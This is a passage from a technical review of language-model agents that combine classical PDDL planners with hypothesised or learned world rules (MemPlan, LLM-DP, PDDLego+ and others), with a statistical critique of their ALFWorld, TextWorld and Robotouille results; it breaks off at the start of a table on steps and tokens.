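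Researchers planned with imagined worlds before large language models existed. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) describes a planner called SDR, short for "Sample, Determinize, Replan". SDR picks one possible starting world, plans as if every observation will match it, and plans again when an observation doesn't. One alternative is to prepare a branch for every possible observation in advance, but the resulting tree of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

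SDR represents what the agent knows more carefully than LLM-DP does. Its planner distinguishes "the coin is in the corridor" from "the agent knows that the coin is in the corridor", and the goal must hold in every world that is still possible. A plan therefore has to include the actions needed to find out whether the coin is there. LLM-DP plans as if an imagined world were real and uses observations to correct it. This works well enough in a text environment where entering a room or opening a drawer shows what is there.

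Brafman and Shani also prove that an idealized version of SDR reaches the goal whenever this is possible, if it starts with a complete list of possible worlds and the domain is suitably connected. A dead end, such as the locking gate on the way to the corridor, would break the second condition, because one wrong guess could lose the game before the agent could plan again. LLM-DP has no such guarantee, and its list of possibilities comes from what the agent has read. It still solved 96% of the tasks in ALFWorld, where a wrong guess usually adds only a few steps.

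### MemPlan: guesses with prices

*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) puts the guesses inside the planning problem so that the planner can compare them. Its language model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, has a smaller role than the models in the other two agents. It turns each observation into facts and later matches the planner's chosen action to one of the commands the environment lists. An ordinary program builds the problem file.

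The program represents an unseen object with a placeholder and puts it in a special location called "limbo". The domain file contains an extra action that moves the object out of limbo. Adapted to the house, it could look like this:

```
(:action assume-found
  :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?r) (in-limbo ?i)
                     (not (searched ?r)))
  :effect (and (not (in-limbo ?i)) (item-in ?i ?r)
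               (searched ?r)
               (increase (total-cost) (hint-cost ?r))))
```

Unlike the original actions, this one can put the coin in a room, but only in the planner's calculations. The planner can now return "open the door, move south, assume the coin is there, take it". The agent carries out only the first action, reads the result, rebuilds the file and plans again.

Each assumption has a price that depends on how relevant the place seems. To calculate relevance, a small text-embedding model compares a description of the goal and the missing object with a description of the place and its surroundings. The price of a guess *h* is

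cost(*h*) = *b* + *s* × max(0, *t* − relevance(*h*)),

where *b* is the base cost of any action, *t* is a threshold and *s* sets the size of the penalty. Song and Hoehndorf use *b* = 1, *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 10. A place with relevance 0.8 is above the threshold, so assuming that the coin is there costs 1. A place with relevance 0.3 falls 0.2 short, so the penalty is 2 and the total is 3.

Suppose that the room behind the door has relevance 0.8 and the corridor 0.3. Ordinary actions cost 1 each, so the planner compares these two plans:

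| Where the plan assumes the coin is | Ordinary actions | Cost of the assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the door | open door, move south, take coin: 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Corridor | move east, take coin: 2 | 3 | 5 |

The lower-cost plan goes south, and the agent finds the coin in three commands. If both assumptions had a cost of 1, the corridor plan would have the lower total cost, 3 instead of 4, and the agent would go east first. The costs influence the choice but don't determine it, because Song and Hoehndorf run Fast Downward in a mode that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan.

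Relevance measures similarity between texts, not probability. It can help in a household, where a recipe ingredient is obviously connected to a fridge, but it helps little when a place is named only "room1". MemPlan also rescales the scores, giving the most relevant candidate about 1 and the least relevant 0. With only two candidates, the penalties would therefore be 1 and 6 even if the original scores were almost the same. Rescaled scores of 0.8 and 0.3 could occur only in a house with more places to look.

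When the agent checks a place and doesn't find the object, the program records the place as "searched", and the precondition of "assume-found" then rules that place out. If the agent found nothing in the pantry, for example, the next plan would have to go to the corridor. Song and Hoehndorf call these exclusions negative memory. The record of observed facts, which they call positive memory, also feeds the relevance scores.

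Placeholders can also stand for equipment. In one cooking game, the recipe required grilled tuna, but the agent hadn't yet identified anything to grill it with. The planner therefore planned to grill the tuna with a placeholder called "unknown_grill_1". No listed command matched that action, so the agent typed an observation command instead and didn't record the tuna as grilled. Later, the program matched the placeholder to a barbecue, and the agent used the command "cook red tuna with BBQ".

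### What MemPlan's parts contribute

Song and Hoehndorf tested the parts by removing them one at a time. They used seven TextWorld tasks in three groups (treasure hunts, cooking and cleaning) and ran each version of the agent three times per task. The score is the share of available points:

| Version | Score | Steps | Repeated checks per run | Invalid actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 1.00 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
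| Every guess costs the same | 1.00 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| No negative memory | 0.64 | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| No placeholders | 0.27 | – | 0 | 0 |
| No trained model for reading observations | 0.55 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| No trained model for choosing commands | 0.45 | 60 | 1 | 9 |
| Neither trained model | 0.36 | 60 | 4 | 12 |

Without placeholders, the planner soon can't find a usable next action, just as it can't find a plan for the hidden coin. If only negative memory is removed, it can still plan, but the agent keeps returning to places it has already searched. Removing the planning weights adds just seven steps, and the agent still earns full points. The score also stayed at 1.00 in all nine combinations of threshold and penalty that Song and Hoehndorf tried.

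The low scores without the trained models show that the agent depends on more than its planner. A correct plan doesn't help if the agent misreads the room or types the wrong command. Song and Hoehndorf trained Qwen on 17,000 examples of reading observations and 9,600 of choosing commands, all from cooking and treasure-hunt games. The training took about 500 GPU hours. In separate tests, the model chose the right command 97% of the time in TextWorld, 96% in ALFWorld and 94% in Robotouille, so it transferred well to environments outside its training data.

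The TextWorld results are hard to interpret. All five scores below 1.00 are multiples of 1/11, rounded to two decimals (0.27 is 3/11 and 0.64 is 7/11), and the average step and error counts are all whole numbers. A single game worth eleven points could easily produce this pattern, but it would be surprising in averages over seven different games.

The paper's example problem file is also puzzling. It comes from the fifth step of a treasure hunt, when the agent had searched three rooms. Yet it lists the connections among twelve rooms, the contents of locked containers, the key that opens each one, and the container that holds the target object. Song and Hoehndorf label these facts as memories of observations, but an agent couldn't normally have observed them all by then. The file also gives every room a penalty of 1, although the formula as described would give the least relevant candidate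 a penalty of 6. If the agent had a source of information besides its observations, the perfect score is weak evidence that it can cope with a hidden world.

Song and Hoehndorf also report that MemPlan scored higher on these games than AriGraph and other agents that put their memories in a language model's context. The same doubts apply to that comparison. In a separate test on ALFWorld, MemPlan solved all 134 tasks with a domain file that came with the environment.

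### Cooking with delays

Robotouille, the cooking simulator, separates planning from exploration because it gives the agent the current state at every step. The language-model-only agents in the original tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did poorly even so. The first four rows below come from those tests, and the last three from Song and Hoehndorf:

| Agent | Synchronous tasks | Asynchronous tasks |
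|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes a whole plan | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o writes a whole plan with reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| ReAct with GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 0% |
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 47% | 11% |
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | 63.6% | 24.7% |
| LLM-DP | 57.9% | 18.5% |
| MemPlan | 71.2% | 41.3% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that 64% of the failures of ReAct with GPT-4o on the synchronous tasks came from misunderstanding the goal, such as using an ingredient without cutting it. On the asynchronous tasks, 53% of failures came from breaking the rule that a station, such as a stove or cutting board, can hold only one item. They then explained the rules in more detail in the prompt and retried 30 of the asynchronous problems. Failures from the one-item rule fell from eight to four, but success rose only from 30% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model made other mistakes instead,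 such as assuming that any meat on a stove was already cooked.

A planner with a correct domain file can't put two items on one station, which may explain part of MemPlan's advantage. But LLM-DP also uses a planner, and with GPT-5.1 it did worse than ReAct. One likely reason is that Robotouille's delayed effects break the assumption that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. LLM-DP updates its record from the stated effects of each action, so it could easily miss a change that happens later.

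MemPlan rebuilds its problem file after every command, so it can record that a patty is cooked as soon as the text mentions it. Song and Hoehndorf suggest that this is why its lead over ReAct was larger on asynchronous tasks (16.6 percentage points) than on synchronous ones (7.6). Placeholders and guesses could not have helped much, since almost nothing in the kitchen is hidden. The agent still failed more than half of the asynchronous tasks. Basic PDDL has no built-in way to state that a patty will be ready in three steps. A domain file can imitate the delay with a counter that every action advances, but without a workaround like this, nothing leads the planner to schedule other work during the wait.

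The evidence for the smaller lead is weak. Song and Hoehndorf ran 151 trials across both kinds of task. If they split the trials about evenly, each success rate has a standard error of five or six percentage points, so a gap of 7.6 points could be due to chance. The gap of 16.6 points is more convincing.

An agent can also use the kitchen's rules without a planner. The agent in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* applies Robotouille's rules to every available action and shows the language model the result of each, one step ahead, before the model chooses. With these previews, a memory of successful runs and warnings about loops, the agent solved up to 97% of the synchronous tasks and 86% of the asynchronous ones. In the same study, ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received no previews, solved 92% and 60%. These scores can't be compared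 directly with MemPlan's because the studies used different language models. But they suggest that beating ReAct with GPT-5.1 isn't enough to settle whether Robotouille requires a planner.

### Where MemPlan can get stuck

MemPlan never reconsiders a place it has ruled out. If the model misses the coin when it reads the description of the pantry, the program marks the pantry as searched and the planner can no longer assume that the coin is there. Once the planner has ruled out the corridor too, it has nowhere left to look. Song and Hoehndorf suggest that doubtful evidence should lower a place's priority instead of removing it, but they haven't tested this.

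The agent also relies on the environment to list the available commands. A game like Zork doesn't list them, so the trained model would have nothing to choose from. Writing a command such as "unlock the grating with the skeleton key" is harder than picking it from a list.

The main limitation is that someone has to supply the rules. ALFWorld came with a domain file, and Song and Hoehndorf built one for Robotouille from its published specifications. For TextWorld, GPT-5.1 drafted the seven files before the tests from a description of the rules and actions. Two of them needed a round of repair, and none changed after that. PDDLEGO and LLM-DP have the same limitation. PDDLego+, a successor to PDDLEGO, removes it by having the model write the domain file as well.

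An agent with a fixed domain file cannot correct some mistakes during a game. Suppose the file for the house omitted the rule that a closed door blocks movement. MemPlan's planner would choose "move south" from the kitchen, and the model would find no matching command in the list. The agent would type "look", learn nothing new, build the same problem file and choose "move south" again. Its memory records where objects are and where they aren't, but it cannot record that an action works differently from its description.

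## What happens when the agent must write the rules itself?

In PDDLego+, the language model writes both the domain file and the problem file, and it can revise both during the game. Gong and colleagues compare writing a domain file to designing a program's functions, and writing a problem file to calling them. In PDDLEGO, Zhang and colleagues supplied the domain file, so the model only had to write the problem file.

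### Why rules are harder than facts

A model can copy most of the problem file for the three-room house from the descriptions. For the domain file, it first has to invent predicates. "There is a closed door to the south" could become a fact about one room, a fact about two rooms, or a separate door object. The model then has to work out every precondition and effect, including those that no description mentions. Opening the pantry door, for instance, opens it from both sides. If the model's rule deletes only the kitchen's "closed-door" fact, the agent can enter the pantry, but its plan for getting out will include opening a door that is already open. An error in a rule can spoil any plan that uses the action, while a wrong fact usually misleads the agent about only one place.

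Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested 16 models on this task with descriptions of 101 domains. The models received the predicates and the names and parameters of the actions, so they only had to supply the preconditions and effects. The score for each was F1, which combines the share of the model's conditions that are correct (precision, *P*) with the share of the correct conditions that the model found (recall, *R*):

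F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects when it had no chance to correct its file. Most errors were omissions. A file can have a high F1 and still contain a serious error. In the house, "move" has three preconditions: the agent is in the first room, the rooms are connected, and no closed door lies between them. A model that lists only the first two has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 80%, but its planner will plan routes through closed doors.

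Newer models still get preconditions right less often than effects. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. In their tests on the same domains, DeepSeek-R1 reached about 70% on preconditions and 77% on effects after three rounds of correction. Writing one action at a time, as in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024), also helped. Before any correction, 65% of the files written this way were readable, compared with 32% when the model wrote the whole file at once.

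Using another language model to check the rules may not help much. When Hu and colleagues had people and a model look for errors in the same generated rules, the people and the model agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). An agent in a game can get better corrections by trying an action and seeing what happens.

### The two loops of PDDLego+

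PDDLego+ starts with the names and parameters of the actions, of which there are two in Coin Collector and ten in ALFWorld. Each step then works like this:

1. The model reads the latest description, its earlier files and the history, and writes new versions of both files. The goal is usually a small one, such as reaching an unvisited room.
2. Fast Downward looks for a plan. If there is a solver error, the model reads the error message and revises the files, up to five times. This is the inner loop.
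3. The agent carries out the plan. If there is a simulation error, the program undoes the plan's earlier commands and gives the model the game's error message. The model revises its files and the agent returns to the planner, again up to five times. This is the outer loop.
4. If the whole plan works, the new descriptions go into the next step.

The trial ends in failure if either loop reaches its limit. In the worst case, a single step could take more than twenty model calls.

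The inner loop can find only mistakes that stop the planner. The outer loop checks the rules against the game, but only the rules that the current plan uses.

### A flawed rule in Coin Collector

Gong and colleagues published a successful run with OpenAI's o3-mini that shows how long a bad rule can survive. The agent began in a kitchen with closed doors to the south and west. The model's first domain file had one predicate for closed doors and one for open doors, and the precondition for moving was:

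```
(and (at ?from) (door-open ?from ?to ?dir))
```

Under this rule, the agent can move only through an open door, so the file can't represent a passage without a door. That didn't matter in the kitchen, where both exits had doors.

| Step | Exits the agent could see | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen: closed doors south and west | open door to south, move south | reached the backyard |
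| 2, first try | backyard: passages to the driveway and street, an open door back to the kitchen, a closed door west | open door to south, move south | error: no door to open |
| 2, after repair | the same | move south | reached the driveway |
| 3 | driveway: only the way back | move north, move east | reached the street |
| 4 | street: closed door north, passage back to the backyard | open door to north, move north | found the coin in a supermarket |

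An open passage connected the backyard to the driveway, but the rules allowed only doors, so the model recorded a closed door between them. The planner then planned to open it. After the game returned an error message, the model added two predicates, one for connections with a door and one for connections without, and the new plan worked.

Finding the flaw depended on luck. If the model had recorded the passage as an open door, the planner would have returned "move south", the game would have accepted it, and the flaw would have stayed in the file.

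### Results with four models

Gong and colleagues ran 100 trials per model in each environment, except for o4-mini, which had 20. The language-model-only baseline chose one command at a time and could retry after an error. A third agent wrote both PDDL files but couldn't repair them. These are the success rates:

| Environment and model | Language model only | PDDL without repair | PDDLego+ |
|---|---|---|---|
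| Coin Collector, o3-mini | 52% | 49% | 86% |
| Coin Collector, o4-mini | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| Coin Collector, DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 5% | 41% |
| Coin Collector, GPT-4.1 | 94% | 12% | 48% |
| ALFWorld, o3-mini | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| ALFWorld, o4-mini | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 19% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 | 5% | 1% | 7% |

The paper reports that PDDLego+ beat the baseline in six of the eight pairs of model and environment, all except DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 in Coin Collector. But its detailed results show that with o4-mini in ALFWorld both agents solved four of 20 tasks, so the correct count is five. Two of those five leads are only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. o4-mini's lead in Coin Collector is larger, but it rests on 19 wins against 14. Only o3-mini's results are strong evidence for PDDLego+, and GPT-4.1's results in Coin Collector are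 equally strong evidence against it.

GPT-4.1 played Coin Collector best without PDDL, but it couldn't reliably repair the PDDL files it wrote. It fixed 59% of its solver errors in that game, while o3-mini made far fewer errors and fixed 74% of them. For o3-mini, almost all of the advantage of using PDDL came from repair, since the version without repair did slightly worse than the baseline in both environments.

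### Larger houses and harder actions

More rooms made no difference to PDDLego+ with o3-mini, but the other two models with 100 trials did worse in larger houses. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials:

| Task | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector, 3 rooms | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Coin Collector, 5 rooms | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| Coin Collector, 7 rooms | 85% | 60% | 45% |
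| Coin Collector, 9 rooms | 90% | 35% | 30% |
| Coin Collector, 11 rooms | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| ALFWorld, basic actions | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| ALFWorld, cleaning | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| ALFWorld, cooling | 55% | 5% | 20% |
| ALFWorld, heating | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| ALFWorld, slicing and others | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that extra rooms add little difficulty once an agent has learned to open doors and move. That fits o3-mini, whose baseline did worse with more rooms. The other models still had to keep a longer problem file correct, and each extra step gave them another chance to fail a repair.

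In ALFWorld, the o3-mini baseline solved only tasks with basic actions, while PDDLego+ also solved some that required cleaning, cooling or heating. PDDLego+ succeeded in only one of its 20 trials on slicing tasks, which require a sharp tool as well as the object to be sliced.

### Errors that remained

Gong and colleagues examined 27 unresolved errors from failed ALFWorld trials with o3-mini. About a third were syntax or type errors, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as a rule for putting down an object that didn't require the agent to be holding it. The rest were mistakes in the problem file. In these cases, the model added a wine bottle it had never seen, set the goal of finding an object the agent already held, or left out a room when it rewrote the file. A correct domain file would therefore have prevented only some of the failures.

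They also tested whether an agent could reuse the rules from a successful run. They took ten domain files per environment from successful o3-mini runs and had the models write only the problem files. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did better with the borrowed rules, but o3-mini didn't. Only three of the ten Coin Collector files were complete:

| Domain file | Number of files | Trials won |
|---|---|---|
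| Complete | 3 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| No starting room in the rule for opening doors | 5 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| No check for closed doors in the rule for moving | 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Winning a game is weak evidence that an agent's rules are correct, since seven of the ten files from winning runs had a serious gap. The three complete files did better, but with so few, the size of the advantage is uncertain. They still lost a third of their trials, presumably because the model could make mistakes in the problem file.

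### Help for PDDLego+ and for the baseline

PDDLego+ gets a good deal of help from its prompt. In Coin Collector, the prompt includes the goal `(at ?location)`, and the model only has to fill in an unvisited room. In ALFWorld, the prompt separates finding the object from using it, supplies goal templates for the search, and explains how to heat, clean, cool, slice and examine things. Gong and colleagues also wrote new error messages for both games, such as one explaining that the agent can't slice without a knife, because the original replies were often too vague to guide a repair.

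With a simpler prompt, o3-mini's success rate fell from 86% to 68% in Coin Collector and from 38% to 7% in ALFWorld, where the baseline scored 5%. The large lead in ALFWorld therefore depends on the detailed prompt. Adding back either the goal templates or the practical hints alone gave 2% in ALFWorld, so the model needed both.

The baseline gets most of the same help. Its prompt includes the forms of the commands, the history and the error from a rejected command, and it can retry up to five times. In ALFWorld, it gets the two-stage strategy and the advice about heating, cleaning, cooling and slicing, but not the specific instructions for examining an object with a lamp. It doesn't need PDDL goal templates. However, it must reply with only a command, so GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, can't write out thoughts as it could in ReAct.

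The retry limit may have hurt the baseline too. In Coin Collector, o3-mini's failed runs lasted 8.9 steps on average, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1. Many of the o3-mini runs probably ended because the model kept sending invalid commands, although it might have recovered if the game had continued.

The reset after a failed plan helps only PDDLego+, because the baseline sends one command at a time and has no earlier part of a plan to undo when a command fails. In one ALFWorld example, the model wrongly recorded that the lettuce it had to clean was in cabinet 27. Its rules also allowed the agent to clean things in a cabinet. The agent went to the cabinet, opened it, saw that it was empty, and failed to clean the lettuce. The program then undid the plan but kept the observation that the cabinet was empty in the model's next prompt, so the agent had explored without changing the game.

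This advantage is probably small in Coin Collector, where the agent can walk back. It would matter much more in Cooking World, where one wrong cut loses the game, and in a real kitchen, which cannot be reset.

### Rules that people correct

Someone who knows the environment can correct the rules before the agent starts. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions in three domains: a household robot, parcel delivery and changing tyres. The model wrote one action at a time and added any new predicate to a shared list. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because a predicate from a later action could reveal a condition missing from an earlier one. For example, the model might not add a predicate for whether a cupboard is closed until it writes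 the action for opening one.

PDDL experts found 59 errors in the results, only three of which were syntax errors. In the household domain, GPT-4 had overlooked that a robot can't pick up an object that has something stacked on it. The experts explained the other 56 errors in ordinary English, and GPT-4 fixed them all after 59 messages.

With the corrected rules, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 delivery tasks. The only failures came from mistranslated goals. GPT-4 alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. When a validator used the corrected rules to point out errors in its plans, it solved 48% and 33%.

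Correcting a rule is more useful than correcting a plan because it helps with every later task. But the experts had to know the right rules, and the planner received a complete and correct starting state. An agent that can't see the whole house at the start would still need a way to explore it.

### Rules learned from failed actions

*Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human expert with trial and error. Its system, PSALM, starts with the predicates, action names and a complete problem file, but not the actions' preconditions or effects. The language model proposes a sequence of actions, and a simulator runs them until one fails. The simulator reports how each successful action changed the state and which precondition the failed action violated. The language model and a simple rule-based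 program use these reports to guess the rules, and the planner tries to solve the problem with them. The simulator resets after every failed attempt.

PSALM keeps a degree of belief for each possible precondition and effect. The first time the language model proposes one, its belief is 1. After that, the update is

new belief = 0.8 × old belief + 0.2 × *m*,

where *m* is 1 if the model proposes the condition again and 0 if it doesn't. A condition that the model proposes once and then omits twice falls to 0.8 and then to 0.64, so it has a 64% chance of appearing in the next domain file. A bad guess therefore fades gradually. Conditions that the rule-based program finds in the simulator's feedback keep their full belief.

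The system learned all the correct rules in seven domains from planning competitions, using one task from each. The planner then solved all 20 tasks in each domain, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved an average of 36% when it wrote plans directly. Versions without the language model in one of its two roles also learned all the rules but usually needed more actions, so the model mainly made exploration more efficient.

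Without the error messages, PSALM still learned the very simple Gripper domain, but it needed seven times as many actions, and it failed to learn the rules of Termes, in which a robot builds towers. An agent in a game that replies "Nothing happens" would face the same difficulty, and it would also lack the complete state that PSALM received.

### Rules written as programs

An agent can also write its rules in an ordinary programming language. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had a language model write a Python program consistent with what the agent has seen so far. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one function predicts the next state after an action and another predicts the reward. The agent can plan by running the program, without calling the language model again.

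The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can use it to find a route to a reward. In the three-room house, before the agent has seen the coin, an optimistic program might predict that opening the south door leads to it, which would give the agent a reason to try the door. If the pantry turned out to be empty, the model would have to revise the program. Tang and colleagues report that, in grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than ReAct-style agents.

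*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, rerun and verify a world model written as code. But an agent may still choose poor actions using code that predicts an environment fairly well. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs from recorded runs in seven text environments. A validator replayed other recorded runs and reported where a program's predictions differed from the real text. The model then proposed repairs, and the system kept only those that improved results across those runs. This guards against repairs that fix one example but break others.

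An agent then used the program to predict the immediate result of up to eight possible commands, and a language model chose among them. The simplest version of PatchWorld had an average success rate of 76.4% across the seven environments, against 74.4% for ReAct. In ALFWorld, however, all the learned programs scored below ReAct's 17.5%. They ranged from 3.5% for an adapted WorldCoder to 10%, and PatchWorld's simplest version scored 6%. In Maze, the simplest version scored 100% and ReAct 83.3%, but every Maze score is a multiple of one sixth. This suggests that there were very few mazes, so the gap may be due to a single maze.

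The adapted version of WorldCoder learned from recorded text and looked only one step ahead, so these results don't test the system as Tang and colleagues designed it. They do show that predicting the wording of a reply differs from predicting what matters for a decision. When Bai and colleagues added a table of exact replies from the training runs, the predicted text became more accurate, but the average success rate fell to 72.9%. A PDDL planner doesn't have this problem because it works with facts and doesn't predict sentences.

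### Teams of repair agents

In the system that La Malfa and colleagues tested on PlanBench, several specialised agents repair the PDDL. One fixes syntax, another removes invented predicates, and others check the constraints or simplify the starting state. A language model called the orchestrator chooses which agent to run next, and a planner and validator test the result.

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) replaced the orchestrator with a small model that runs on a single graphics card. They trained it on sequences of repairs that had ended in a plan the validator accepted. They also expanded the team to 21 agents, five of which repair plans without calling a language model. The small model did at least as well as GPT-5-mini in the same role and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. Its orchestration cost $0.004 per task, compared with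 $0.18 for GPT-5-mini.

The validator in this loop checks plans only against the PDDL that the agents wrote, so it would accept a plan based on a wrong rule. PDDLego+ can detect such a mistake by sending the plan's commands to the game.

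## What do the ALFWorld results show about the planner's contribution?

ALFWorld is the most common benchmark for comparing agents with and without a planner, and most studies use the same 134 test tasks. A planner-backed agent may score higher because it has a better language model, or because its domain file gives it rules that the other agent has to discover by trial and error. Only the gain that remains after accounting for these differences comes from the planner's search.

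The table below combines results from three studies. Dagan and colleagues (2023) tested LLM-DP, which plans in hypothetical worlds. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) gave a language-model-only agent the rules in English in *RPMS*. Song and Hoehndorf compared several other agents with MemPlan, which adds guesses with penalties to the problem file. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

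| Comparison | Agent | Language model | Rules supplied | Planner | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DP, 2023 | ReAct | GPT-3.5 | no | no | 73 (54%) | 46–63% |
| | LLM-DP | GPT-3.5 | yes | yes | 128 (96%) | 91–98% |
| | LLM-DP, random guesses | GPT-3.5 | yes | yes | 128 (96%) | 91–98% |
| RPMS, 2026 | ReAct | Llama 3.1 8B | no | no | 48 (36%) | 28–44% |
| | ReAct with rules | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | no | 68 (51%) | 42–59% |
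| | ReAct with rules and memory | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | no | 80 (60%) | 51–68% |
| | ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | no | 116 (87%) | 80–91% |
| | ReAct with rules and memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | no | 132 (98.5%) | 95–100% |
| MemPlan, 2026 | Commands only | GPT-4o | no | no | 28 (21%) | 15–29% |
| | Commands only, with rules | GPT-4o | yes | no | 115 (86%) | 79–91% |
| | ReAct | GPT-4o | no | no | 111 (83%) | 76–88% |
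| | ReAct | GPT-5.1 | no | no | 132 (98.5%) | 95–100% |
| | PDDLego+, standard replies | not listed | no | yes | 124 (92.5%) | 87–96% |
| | PDDLego+, detailed errors | not listed | no | yes | 127 (94.8%) | 90–97% |
| | MemPlan | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | yes | yes | 134 (100%) | 97–100% |

### A better language model

ReAct's ALFWorld score rose from 54% with GPT-3.5 to 83% with GPT-4o and 98.5% with GPT-5.1, without a planner or a list of rules. Dagan and colleagues cite 64% for the original ReAct with an older model, and suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2023 score was lower because it tended to chat instead of sending valid commands.

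The results from Yuan and colleagues show the language model's effect more clearly, because they used the same prompt and 50-command limit for each model. ReAct solved 36% of the tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, 72% with Llama 3.1 70B and 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the model therefore raised ReAct's success rate by about 50 percentage points, more than LLM-DP's lead over ReAct in 2023.

### Knowledge of the rules

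The RPMS rule manual contains general advice on searching, a procedure for each type of task, and the preconditions and effects of actions. Some of these effects contradict common sense. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent heats a mug at the microwave while still holding it, so a model that tries to put the mug inside first makes a mistake.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the rules alone added 20 solved tasks, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of objects successfully examined under a lamp fell from 10 to 6 out of 18. Memories of earlier tasks added another 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules and memory together raised the total from 116 to 132, the same as ReAct with GPT-5.1.

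Much of GPT-4o's 65-point gain, from 21% to 86%, may reflect a weak baseline rather than the value of rules. In that experiment, the model wrote only commands, and the one change was adding a description of the actions, objects and rules to its prompt. But *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 78.4% on 134 ALFWorld tasks without written reasoning, and 80.6% with ReAct. Unless the prompt in *SGG-ReflAct* also explained the rules, the agent that scored 21% probably lacked something more basic, such as clear instructions about the form of a command.

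### Search

None of the three comparisons isolates the planner's search, because none gives the same model the same rules with and without a planner. The closest is between GPT-4o with rules, which solved 115 tasks, and LLM-DP, which solved 128 with the weaker GPT-3.5. The studies differ in their prompts and limits, but the gap suggests that a planner can make up for a weaker model.

LLM-DP's random version shows how little the language model had to contribute. The model only translated the instruction into a goal, and a program then randomly guessed where the objects were. This worked as well as asking GPT-3.5 for likely locations. GPT-3.5's guesses only shortened the search, from an average of 15.0 commands to 13.2, and they accounted for most of LLM-DP's tokens. LLM-DP used 633,000 tokens for all the tasks, compared with 67,000 for the random version and 9.16 million for ReAct.

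A stronger model needs less help from a planner because ALFWorld's plans are short. *Cloud vs. Local Multimodal Models for Embodied Task Planning* (Benke, 2026) lists expert solutions of four to nine commands for one task of each type. Once the agent has found a mug it must heat, it only has to pick up the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, and take it to the right place. The RPMS manual gives such a procedure for each type of task, so the RPMS agent doesn't have to work one out.

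Looking ahead without a planner also added little in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The agent uses a language model to predict the result of each possible command, scores the results, and chooses a command. With the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, it solved 60.4% of the tasks when it considered one command at a time and 65.7% when it considered up to eight. Plain ReAct solved 20.1%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the agent. The agent looks only one step ahead, unlike a classical planner, but the result also suggests that comparing alternatives isn't the main difficulty in ALFWorld.

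### Two tasks out of 134

MemPlan solved all 134 tasks, and ReAct with GPT-5.1 solved 132 (98.5%). Song and Hoehndorf calculate their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing 134 results at random, with replacement, from the observed ones. This method can't show uncertainty about a perfect score, because every sample drawn from 134 successes also has a perfect score.

The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula instead. For an agent that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the limits are

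(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a perfect score the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which is 134/137.84, or 97.2%. The interval for 132 solved tasks runs from 94.7% to 99.6%, so the two overlap widely.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, so they can be compared more directly on the tasks that only one of them solved. There are two of these, and MemPlan solved both. If the agents were equally reliable, the same agent would solve both tasks half of the time, so this result is no evidence that MemPlan is more reliable.

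If one agent solves every task, another must fail at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, for six failures and 6.3% for five. An agent that solves 97% of ALFWorld's tasks is therefore hard to distinguish from one that solves them all, although the difference could matter to someone who uses a household robot every day.

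### Steps and tokens

Since the success rates are so close, Song and Hoehndorf emphasise efficiency. They count every failed run at its full length, and the limit is 150 commands, so a few failures can raise an average considerably. The third column below estimates the average for successful runs by assuming that every failed run reached the limit:

| Agent | Commands per task | Estimate for successful runs | Tokens for all tasks |
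|---|---|---|---|
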